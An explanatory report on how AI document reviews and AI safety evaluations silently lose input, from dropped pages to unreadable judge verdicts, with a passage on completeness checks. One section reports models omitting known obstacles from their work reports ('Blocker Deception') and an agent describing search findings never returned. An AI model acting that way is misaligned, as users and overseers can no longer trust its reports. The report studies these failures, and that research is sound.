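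The correction then distorted the trend in the opposite direction. Public Health England added the backlog to the totals for 3 and 4 October, raising them to 12,872 and 22,961. Cases appeared to have more than tripled in two days. Without the backlog, the two days averaged about 10,000 cases.

The agency found the fault itself, overnight between 2 and 3 October, and announced it on 4 October. It could recover every case because the laboratories' original files still existed. As a temporary fix, it split the data into smaller batches so that no template would fill up.

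### What the lost cases did

The error delayed contact tracing for thousands of infected people, and Fetzer and Graeber used it to estimate what tracing achieves. This is normally hard to measure because areas with good tracing may differ from areas with poor tracing in many other ways, and no health authority would withhold tracing at random. The spreadsheet error had a similar effect by accident, since it delayed far more cases in some areas than in others. The economists compared what happened next in the more and less affected areas.

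Fetzer and Graeber associated the error with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. The later journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), compared cases that received proper tracing with those the system initially missed. Proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths over the following six weeks.

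These estimates assume that chance determined which of several comparable areas lost more cases. Suppose two towns each had 200 positive tests that week, and the process dropped 100 from the first and 20 from the second because of where their results fell in the files. If the order of the files was arbitrary, a later surge in the first town is good evidence that late tracing caused harm. But if the first town lost more cases because its outbreak was accelerating and its results arrived in the fullest files, infections there would have risen faster anyway. Similar trends in the two towns before 25 September would make chance more plausible, but could not rule out a new outbreak during the week of the error.

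The loss was far from random between days because the row limit made the total loss depend on the number of cases. It can still be close to random between areas, because the order of the files determined whose cases fell beyond the limit.

It is less certain whether the wrong figures changed any government decision. On 5 October, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that the chief medical officer's assessment of the epidemic had not substantially changed, and that the error had not affected the basis for the previous week's decisions on local restrictions. Officials also had evidence that did not pass through the templates, such as hospital admissions and random surveys of infection. The harm that Fetzer and Graeber estimated came from the delay in tracing, so it would have occurred even if no minister had looked at the daily totals.

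### Why some losses become public

These two cases cannot show how often input loss damages a review, because specific circumstances exposed them both. The contract review became public because a source leaked the code and results, journalists could check them against public records, and the cancellations were already a political controversy. The Covid error was discovered because the laboratories had kept the original data and the agency was publishing a national figure every day. A company that uses a model to screen its own inspection reports may have no outside reader, no public record, and no reason to reopen the originals.

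Whether anyone notices the error also depends on the type of conclusion. When a review wrongly flags a contract, the supplier loses money and staff lose a service, and either may complain. A wrong all-clear prompts no such complaint at first. If an accident later exposes the hazard, investigators may blame the model's judgement or the original inspection without checking whether the model received the page.

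Both cases also involved a fixed limit, which is unusually easy to prove because an investigator can point to the number 10,000 in a script or to the last row of a spreadsheet. When a vision-language model skips a paragraph, or a search ranks the decisive passage 31st and returns 30, there may be no comparable line of code to find. Truncation is therefore probably overrepresented among known cases.

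Losses that change nothing are also rarely reported, so published cases probably exaggerate the harm that a typical loss does, while leaving out many harmful losses that nobody has noticed. An organisation that wants to know how often it loses input would have to draw a random sample of its past reviews, including those that found nothing wrong, and compare the original documents with what the model received.

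## Do models notice that something is missing?

Models often fail to notice missing content, and even when they do notice, they may not report it or take it into account in their conclusions. In the ceiling-lift contract, for example, the VA's model labelled every field "not found" and still gave a verdict. Noticing a gap, reporting it and stopping are separate abilities, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

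### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and GitHub code changes. They gave each model both the original and the shortened copy and asked it to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 tests averaged about 5,000 tokens, well within the input limits of all 14 models.

The table shows F1 scores as percentages, so both missed lines and wrongly listed ones count against a model.

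| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A simple program could get a perfect score by comparing the two texts line by line. The models did much better at finding added lines than deleted ones. Three models tested on added lines scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes, so the length of the texts does not explain the low scores on deleted lines.

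Models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a run of consecutive deletions is easier to reproduce than scattered single lines. The scoring may explain part of the effect, because each wrongly listed line lowers F1 more when few lines are missing.

These results are from 2025. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top. The much stronger models of late 2026 may do far better, and an agent that can run code could write a program to compare the extracted text with the original. But a model reviewing extracted text normally doesn't have the original.

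### The attention hypothesis

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use to relate one part of a text to another. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. Every token it can draw on has a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the model gives to that token's value:

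weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j, d is the number of entries in each key, and the sum covers all the tokens the model can draw on. A deleted line has no keys in the shortened copy, so a query can't match it the way it could match an added line. Because the weights always add up to 1, the model's attention goes to the remaining text, such as a similar line nearby.

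To test this idea, the researchers put either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had deleted a line.

| Text at each gap | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Ten underscores | 81.3 | 46.5 | 54.5 |
| "Missing line" | 83.3 | 52.1 | 62.1 |

Scores rose by an average of 35.7% relative to the version without markers, or about 16 points, across both markers and all three models. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows a model where to look. The model can then find the neighbouring lines in the original and copy out the one between them. A marker would help a person in the same way. The experiment therefore supports the claim that gap markers work more strongly than the claim that attention is the reason models need them.

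### Checking a note against its source

*AbsenceBench* deleted whole lines and left the rest unchanged. A missing fact is harder to find when the two texts being compared use different words. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this in medicine, where AI "scribes" write clinical notes from recorded consultations. A second model, called a judge, may then check each note against the transcript.

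The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, this happened 79–94% of the time for added or altered facts but only 50–63% of the time for omissions. When judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete notes.

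Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce usable detection. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the flawed notes and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the intact ones. Another caught 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%.

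Both versions still missed most omissions, even though they had the full transcript. They also failed when a fact was removed from one part of the note but remained in another, where a doctor may not think to look for it.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. When two entries were missing, the models found them 10–15% of the time. A model with 72 billion parameters found 37.5%, but it also proposed about 5.5 unnecessary additions to each complete list, compared with 1.1 for the smaller models. An auditor would have to check those false alarms to find the real gaps.

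### Faults in the middle of a task

A model that can't compare its input with the source can only infer a loss from the material it has. Agents were in roughly this position in Kraishan's fault-injection experiment, which covered six models and 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. They treated something as a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors, 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values, and 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

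The explicit errors came from a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. Agents treated all three as problems about equally often, even though each required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result.

The 58.8% rate may not hold for missing content, because the silent fault mostly altered content. The software changed a number by 20–60%, replaced a field or dropped one element from a list, and Kraishan reports a single rate for all these changes. An altered number can contradict something else the agent knows, as when a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity. A shortened list looks wrong only if the agent has seen the longer version or knows how many entries to expect. The failures in the *SilentProbe* study of commercial data services were closer to missing content, and models detected them in only 12%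 of cases.

The experiment also can't separate noticing from reporting. Another model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, so an agent that noticed a fault but said nothing was counted as not noticing.

Kraishan then added an instruction for two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to "briefly check whether the result is what you expected" after every tool call. The models treated silent faults as a problem in 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it. *Tools Fail* (2024), which Kraishan cites, found that a short warning improved detection. But the models in that study were judging a single output on request, while Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a longer task.

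More reasoning did not help either. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a standard model from the same family. The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They were no better at completing the task the way they would have without the fault.

Silent faults did little harm by that measure, because a wrong value that an agent only reads doesn't change the files or bookings the agent leaves behind. But the wrong value can change what the agent tells the user, which is the whole result of a document review.

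### Obstacles that models leave out of reports

A model can also know about an obstacle and not mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats the card's summary that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

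The word "known" distinguishes this from the failures in the clinical notes. Suppose an agent tries to open 40 inspection reports, gets an error for one, and writes that it found no failed tests. The failure is silent only for the user, who would have seen the same sentence if the agent had read all 40. In the ToolUniverse audit, by contrast, agents usually disclosed explicit errors but often didn't mention silent ones, which they may not have noticed.

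OpenAI says instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Kraishan's instruction had no such effect, but it asked agents to check their results, a different task from reporting an obstacle they already know about. It may be easier to change what a model discloses than what it notices, but the two companies' models and the tests were too different to settle this.

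### When a search tool reports a failed search

A search tool returns its best-matching passages even if none of them contains the answer, so an agent receives irrelevant text instead of a sign that the search failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tests what agents do if the tool reports the failure.

The researchers used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they deleted the articles that contained the answer and any other passage that mentioned it. The agent could search up to eight times and could answer "unknown", which they counted as abstaining. Since no remaining passage contained the answer, the agent could answer correctly only from what it had learned in training.

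With the ordinary tool, three of the agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) abstained on an average of 24.4% of these questions and answered 64.5% wrongly. The researchers then replaced the passages with a message that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Abstention rose to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell to 10.5%.

The message had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models tested. Their abstention rate rose from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory, but about 43% of their responses were wrong. The scoring matched strings of text, so it probably counted some correct answers as wrong.

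Answering from memory can be useful for questions about Wikipedia. But a model has no memory of a private inspection report, so it can't determine whether valve 7 failed unless it receives the right page. The study didn't test private documents, so it's unclear whether the two models would abstain more often on them or guess.

A smaller agent, Search-R1, abstained on less than 1% of the questions. Its developers had trained it with a reward for correct answers but none for "unknown". After the search tool refused, the agent searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described findings that the tool had never returned.

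### The wording of the message

The researchers tried five messages. Separately, they tried telling agents in the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task) to answer "unknown" if the search results did not support an answer. The table shows how often the agents abstained when the answer was missing.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
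|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% | 1.4% |
| The passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | Sonnet only: 2.8% |
| A short code meaning "no result" | 79.5% | 2.9% |
| The code with an explanation | 83.7% | 3.2% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 5.9% |
| The usual passages, with the instruction in the system prompt | 32.3% | 17.3% |

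For the first group, removing the irrelevant passages made the largest difference. Warning the agents that the passages might be irrelevant had little effect while they could still read them. The explanation and advice mattered most for Haiku 4.5, which abstained on about 50% of the questions with the short code, 57% with the explanation and 81% with the advice.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded more to the system prompt than to anything the tool returned, but they still tried to answer most of the questions. A message that works with one model may therefore fail with its replacement, so a developer would need to retest it after each upgrade.

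### Agents that lose earlier results

Long tasks create another opportunity for loss. An agent may read a document early on and need a figure from it much later, after its software has shortened or summarised the history. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, express what the agent has to keep as a number of bits:

required information = log₂ N

Here N is the number of situations the agent must be able to tell apart for the rest of the task. Suppose an agent has read 16 valve test results. If it only has to report whether any valve failed, there are two possibilities, and one bit is enough. If someone may ask about any individual valve, there are 2¹⁶ possible combinations of passes and failures, and the agent needs 16 bits. The summary "one valve failed" is enough to answer the first question, but not to determine whether a particular valve failed.

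The researchers gave four models a task that alternated between storing values and recalling them. The models could be asked for any of the last eight values, but the software kept only the most recent four. When the required value was missing, the models answered correctly 11.3% of the time. Restoring it raised accuracy to 100%, so the errors came from the missing information rather than the difficulty of the task. Adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 0%, possibly because the models used that value.

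One missing value can also cause errors in later steps. In a 64-step task where each sum depended on earlier sums, one run had 19 errors at steps with missing inputs and 26 more where the agent correctly added numbers that were already wrong. An audit could go wrong in the same way if an agent carried an incomplete subtotal from one report to the next.

Having enough storage did not prevent these losses. In one test, a memory system had room for all 16 results the agent might need, but it kept the most recently used ones instead. Its accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 93.4% for a system that kept the right 16.

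These experiments measured whether the answers were correct, so they don't show how often the agents noticed the loss or would have reported it. In a separate recovery test, a model could reread earlier results to reconstruct a missing one. It succeeded in 69 of 88 attempts, each time with the minimum number of reads. In the other 19, it stopped before it had read everything it needed.

### When gap markers help

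A pipeline can insert a gap marker only if it detects that something has been lost. Software that cuts a contract off at 10,000 characters can easily report how much it removed. OCR software that finds no text on page 23 can report that, even if it can't determine whether the page was blank. But vision-language models that skip a paragraph and parsers that miss a block of text usually leave no record of the loss. Fox and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't insert the markers used in *AbsenceBench* without already knowing where the gaps are.

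A search tool has to estimate whether it has missed something. In the main experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, the tool refused at the right times because the researchers had deleted the answers and knew which questions were affected. They also tested realistic detectors with Qwen3-8B. A detector based on search-result scores refused to answer only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 37% in the other. A language model that judged the passages refused 61% and 71%, but it also refused 28% of the answerable questions in one dataset and about a third in the other. Too many false refusals would also make a review incomplete, because questions the tool could have answered would go unanswered.

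The model also has to act on the marker. A marker normally appears next to text that survived, and in that way it resembles the low-confidence warning that agents mostly ignored. A note such as "pages 23–25 are missing" is more specific and might work better. The markers in *AbsenceBench* did help alongside surviving text, but the models' only task was to find gaps. None of these experiments tested a specific marker while a model was reviewing a document for something else.

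A model that takes account of a marker still lacks the missing content. In the pumping-station report, a marker on page 23 could change the answer from "no failed tests" to "no failed tests on the 39 pages with readable text". To find out about valve 7, the model or a person would have to go back to the scan. The software that inserted the marker can also send the report to a person whenever a page is missing, which would work even with a model that ignores markers.

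## How does lost data distort evaluations of AI systems?

When one model grades another, content can go missing in two places. The grading model, or judge, may receive an incomplete transcript or incomplete reference documents, and the program that adds up the scores may fail to read the judge's verdict. Either loss can change a safety score. If a verdict is unreadable, the evaluator must also choose a rule for handling the missing score.

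### How a verdict gets lost

Suppose an AI agent performs 200 tasks and a judge reads each transcript. The judge is told to end its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". A scoring program looks for one of those words and calculates the share of safe transcripts.

The program finds no verdict if the judge refuses to discuss a dangerous transcript, reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, or answers in an unexpected form, such as "this depends on whether the user had permission". The program can then drop the transcript, or count it as safe or unsafe.

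Evaluation tools differ in how they score an item when the judge's verdict is unreadable. Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), marks the item as "unscored" and leaves it out of the average, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. If the model under test gives an answer in the wrong format, Inspect normally counts it as incorrect, because that model is at fault and not the judge. Thinking Machines' code scores an item with an unreadable verdict as a failure, according to the company's software documentation page *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError*. A program can also count lost verdicts as passes, for example if it searches only for the word "unsafe" and treats every other response as safe.

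### Three safety scores from the same verdicts

Suppose the judge labels 160 of the first agent's transcripts safe and 20 unsafe, and the program can't read the other 20 verdicts. A second agent performs the same tasks and gets 170 safe verdicts and 30 unsafe ones, all readable.

| Rule for unreadable verdicts | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 160/180 = 88.9% safe | 170/200 = 85% safe |
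| Count them as unsafe | 160/200 = 80% safe | 170/200 = 85% safe |
| Count them as safe | 180/200 = 90% safe | 170/200 = 85% safe |

The first agent looks safer under two of the rules and less safe under the other. If 15 of its 20 unreadable transcripts were in fact unsafe, its true score would be 165/200, or 82.5%, and the second agent would be safer. This could happen if the judge refused to grade transcripts because of what the agent did in them, which would make the verdicts missing not at random (MNAR). If a network fault had lost 20 verdicts regardless of their content, dropping them would give roughly the right score.

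### Unreadable answers in the AMEL study

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's earlier answers in a conversation influence its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They answered each question on its own (the baseline) and after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

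The scoring program could not read 5,965 of the 84,088 responses (7.09%), and Temkit dropped them. The share dropped was 9.71% at baseline, 7.38% after mostly "yes" answers, 6.96% after an even split and 6.29% after mostly "no" answers. The uneven loss matters because the study measures the effect of earlier answers by comparing each condition with the baseline, which lost the largest share of its responses.

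Temkit used a chi-squared test to check whether chance could explain the differences:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected values are the numbers of readable and unreadable responses that each condition would have if all four lost responses at the same rate. The result was 96.58, and chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time. The test treats ten repeated answers to the same question as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. It also can't distinguish loss that depends only on the condition from loss that depends on the missing answer.

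Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 produced about two-thirds of the unreadable responses. The program could not read 28.4% of Qwen's responses and 22.3% of Claude's, but it failed on only 4 of 8,190 from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Many of the unreadable responses were conditional, beginning with phrases such as "This depends on". The study also limited most responses to 100 tokens, so some may have ended before the verdict.

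Conditional answers are a reason to suspect MNAR loss, because a model is more likely to hedge on a borderline case. Temkit measures the effect with Cohen's d, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. It was −0.36 for questions on which a model's baseline answers varied most and −0.15 for those on which they never varied, so dropping hedged answers may have removed cases where the effect was largest. For this comparison, Temkit also excluded any question for which a model had fewer than five readable baseline answers. That removed 1,308 of the 8,387 observations (16%), more than twice the share of responses that were unreadable.

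Temkit then recalculated the overall effect twice, first assuming that every unreadable response was the answer that would shrink the effect most, then that every one was the answer that would enlarge it most.

| Treatment of unreadable responses | Overall effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Dropped, as in the main result | −0.17 |
| Filled in to shrink the effect | −0.025 |
| Filled in to enlarge the effect | −0.32 |

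Losing 7% of the responses left the sign of the effect unchanged but its size uncertain by a factor of about 13. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, because every missing answer would have to push the result in the same direction. The smallest estimate is also hard to distinguish from zero. Its t-statistic is −2.33, and the study classes another result, at −2.30, as not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

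Removing Claude Opus 4.6 left the overall effect at −0.17. Temkit does not report the same check for Qwen3 30B, which supplied more of the unreadable responses. The paper also describes the negative effect as a pull towards the earlier answers, but under its own formula a negative score means a shift away from them.

A program can also misclassify a readable response. The first version of the scoring program had broader search patterns for "no" than for "yes" and looked for "no" first. When Temkit corrected this, 1,643 responses changed from "no" to "yes", and the overall effect grew from −0.14 to −0.17.

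### Missing scores in the dental-coach study

A low overall rate of missing scores can hide a much higher rate in one part of an evaluation. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coaches for dental hygiene students. Five judges each scored 1,200 coaching responses on seven measures, so each should have produced 8,400 scores. Gemma-4-31B-it had 137 missing scores, Qwen3.8-27B had 54 and Granite-4.2-30B had 7. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two judges the team used through commercial chat services, had none.

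Even for Gemma, that is only 1.6% of the scores. But 107 of its 137 missing scores were for correctness or completeness, the only two measures for which the judges also received a reference answer. The reference answer made those prompts longer, and Gemma lost scores more often on longer prompts. Rerunning the failed items produced the same gaps, because the team had set the local judges to minimise random variation. A retry can recover a score lost to a network fault, but not if the judge fails the same way each time.

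DeShong and colleagues compared the judges using only the responses that all five had scored on a given measure. For correctness, this left 378 of 400 responses, a loss of 5.5%. They note that the results describe only "the responses that every judge was able to score".

Scores may also have been missing more often for the worse outputs. One of the coaches, a version of Qwen3-8B, produced all 35 responses that reached the length limit, and most of these contained repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. Gemma gave no completeness score for 5 of the 35, or 14%, compared with 4% of all responses. These numbers are small, but if the pattern held more generally, dropping missing scores would remove some of that coach's worst responses from its average.

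### When the choice of rule matters

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025, revised 2026) found that how unreadable verdicts were handled often made little difference to the error rate. Seven models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times under each of three prompts. Of the 52,500 verdicts, 5.8% were unreadable. The choice between counting these as "correct", counting them as "incorrect" and dropping them changed the total error rate by less than 0.02 for five of the models and by at most 0.061 for the other two.

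One reason is that most models produced few unreadable judgements. The smallest model produced more than half of all unreadable judgements, and 23% of its judgements were unreadable. The total error rate may also hide part of the effect, because it adds the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts to the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge reviews 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and 10 verdicts in each group are unreadable. Counting all 20 as "correct" instead of "incorrect" raises the first error rate by 10 percentage points and lowers the second by 10, so the total doesn't change. A safety evaluator who mainly wants to know how often a judge accepts bad outputs would need the two rates separately.

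The loss mattered much more in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which fourteen models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Software could not assign a label to 9.7% of the roughly 193,000 judgements, often because the judge had not copied the feedback or its line number exactly.

The researchers used a majority vote of 14 judges to estimate how much of the feedback was valid, and required at least 8 "valid" votes. A missing vote therefore had the same effect as an "invalid" vote. Feedback with seven "valid" votes, two "invalid" votes and five missing votes would count as invalid, despite the 7–2 majority. Human experts had found about 92.5% of the feedback valid, so treating missing votes as "invalid" was usually wrong.

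The estimates were off by as much as 14.8 percentage points. Jain and colleagues then used approximate matching to recover many of the labels, which reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. They also tried counting feedback as invalid only if at least four judges voted that way. Missing votes barely affected this rule, and its largest error was 2.8 points with the recovered labels. But they chose the threshold of four using human labels, so another evaluator might need a different one.

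Inspect handles panels of judges more cautiously. According to UK AISI, it accepts a grade only if more than half of the full panel returns it, and a judge's unreadable or missing grade doesn't count as a vote. If too few votes remain, Inspect leaves the item unscored.

### Judges with an incomplete record

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) withheld information from an LLM judge. They used RFCs, numbered technical documents that include many internet standards, and an official index that records when a newer RFC replaces an older one. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the older document as current. They gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but removed any sentences in the abstracts that stated the replacement.

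In some tests, the judge also received a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. The researchers had randomly deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| What the judge received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
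| Both documents, no record | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| The record, saying "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The record, saying "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| The record, labelled an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| The record, with a warning that it was incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The statement "no replacement recorded" was true, so an omission was enough to mislead the judges. In 75 of the 77 misses with the "in force" line, the judge passed the answer without objection. A second random deletion produced the same drop, although half of the missing replacements were the same as in the first.

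The warning helped three of the four judges. A similar warning had little effect on the agents in the failed-search experiment, but the judges here also had the evidence that contradicted the record. The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it received the record without the warning.

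Shah and colleagues scored the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts, because a judge can reject a wrong answer for an irrelevant reason. They counted an error as caught only if the judge said the cited document had been replaced. In a pilot where Gemini received only the citation, it objected to all 24 wrong answers but gave the right reason for just 11. In the main test, with both documents and no record, Gemini objected to 22 of 48 correct answers that cited the current document, but never on the grounds that the document was out of date. Scoring only the verdicts would have counted those objections as mistakes about which document was current.

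A control test used questions about dates before the replacement, when the older document was still correct, to check whether judges simply objected to old documents. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 errors, which would have made it look reliable if nothing else had been measured, but it also flagged 43 of 48 correct answers in the control test.

Judges may also detect a conflict that the reply format gives them no way to report. When the format included an option to say that the record and the documents disagreed, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

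When the judge's reply was unreadable, Shah and colleagues scored it as a miss if the answer being judged was wrong and as a false alarm if that answer was correct, so an unreadable reply always counted against the judge. This rule suits a test of the judge, but it requires the right verdict, which an evaluator grading new transcripts normally doesn't know.

The study covers one collection of documents and only 36 distinct missing replacements. Gaps in real records also tend to follow patterns, such as the most recent changes being missing. A safety judge might rely in the same way on an incident log with missing entries, but the study did not test this.

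### What evaluation tools record

Inspect shows the number of scored and unscored items alongside each result. In an example from UK AISI's documentation, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one software error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, counting only the two scored answers. If the error interrupts the model under test, the user can instead have Inspect score the unfinished work. If that work is incorrect, the accuracy becomes 1/3.

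These counts can hide missing verdicts when an evaluator runs each task more than once. If a model gets a task right in one of two runs and the verdict from the other is unreadable, Inspect's default averaging gives the task a perfect score and counts no items as unscored. The detailed log still contains the original results.

By default, Inspect stops an evaluation at the first error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that users can instead allow a share of items, such as 10%, to fail. Inspect then leaves the failed items out of the score and displays a warning. Users can also have Inspect retry failed items, but UK AISI warns that this may distort the results, because the model gets more attempts at the kinds of task that often trigger a bug. If the whole program crashes, completed items may be missing from the log, although users can usually recover them within three days.

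Evaluation software can also lose data through its own faults. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists an October 2026 fix to Inspect, which had read truncated logs as empty and now raises an error for them. Another fix that month corrected two scoring methods that gave a perfect score when standardising the reference answer's text left it blank.

Some tools let developers leave failures out of the log. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, describes an option that skips failed runs so developers can find and rerun them later. If nobody reruns them, the log contains only the runs that worked.

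### Whether evaluators disclose missing data

Some research papers disclose their losses in detail. Temkit reports that a full disk interrupted the Qwen3 30B run, and that restarting it twice by mistake created 2,186 duplicate results. The effect for that model is not significant in the main analysis, which keeps the first copy of each result, but it would have been significant if the analysis had kept the last copy. Zhang and Martinez report excluding 204 of 5,250 combinations of question, model and prompt because they had fewer than three readable ratings.

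These papers are poor evidence of what evaluators usually disclose, because researchers studying the reliability of AI judges have a particular reason to look for missing scores. Inspect's documentation shows that evaluators can obtain the counts, but not that they publish them. So it is unclear how often system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, mention missing transcripts, truncated logs or excluded runs. Even a brief disclosure would help. For the two agents in the example, a reader who knew how many verdicts were safe, unsafe and unreadable could calculate each agent's score under all three rules.

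## Which checks can detect the loss?

An organisation can disclose a loss only if it knows about it. A completeness check compares what reached the model with what the source contained. Such checks range from a few lines of code to days of reading. They are listed below roughly in order of increasing effort, except for agent logs, which take little effort to check but come near the end because they apply only to agents.

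### Counting at every step

Reconciliation means counting the files, pages, rows and characters that enter each step of a pipeline and comparing the counts with what comes out. If 1,000 incident reports enter extraction and 915 come out with text, someone needs to explain the other 85. The originals may be blank, or the parser may be unable to read handwriting. The software can list the 85 file names and put a gap marker in place of each missing report.

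*Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents* (2026) shows why the starting count matters. The study began with 3,965 property questionnaires but passed only 2,781 to a language model. It excluded the other 1,184, or 30%, because they were scans or contained tick marks. A reader who saw only the finished dataset could not tell that these questionnaires existed.

What the software counts also matters. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) studied 7.9 million PDFs collected by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. At the time, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. This limit cut short 23% of the PDFs, but those PDFs held 63% of the text because long documents were more likely to exceed it. Common Crawl raised the limit to five mebibytes in 2025. Foppiano estimates that the new limit would still cut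 short 6% of the same PDFs, which hold 30% of the text.

Counting the files that opened would have missed most of this loss. Foppiano cut the complete originals at the old limit and ran two parsers on the shortened files. One, PyMuPDF, opened 98.9% of them and reported how many pages each had, but it extracted no text from 72.4%. Counting the characters extracted from each page would have exposed the loss.

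Length limits also leave a recognisable trace, because the inputs they cut all end up about the same length. The files that Common Crawl cut off were all stored at about 1.049 million bytes. In the Veterans Affairs review, every contract above the limit would have reached the model at exactly 10,000 characters. Software can flag any input that ends at a known limit, or any length that occurs suspiciously often. This doesn't help with a search tool that always returns 30 passages, because every search ends at the limit. For such a tool, the software needs to compare the number of results returned with the total number of matches, if the tool supplies that total.

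Reconciliation misses losses that barely change the counts. If a parser drops a strike-through or moves a pressure reading to the wrong row, the output still has the right number of pages and about the right number of characters.

### The auditor's completeness test

Auditors have a similar problem when a company leaves transactions out of its books. *AS 1105*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of US public companies, defines completeness as the inclusion of all the transactions and accounts that should be in the financial statements. Another PCAOB standard, *AS 2315*, explains that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items.

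To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can pick shipping documents and check that each has a matching sale in the books. Starting from the books and checking for matching shipping documents would show only whether the recorded sales took place.

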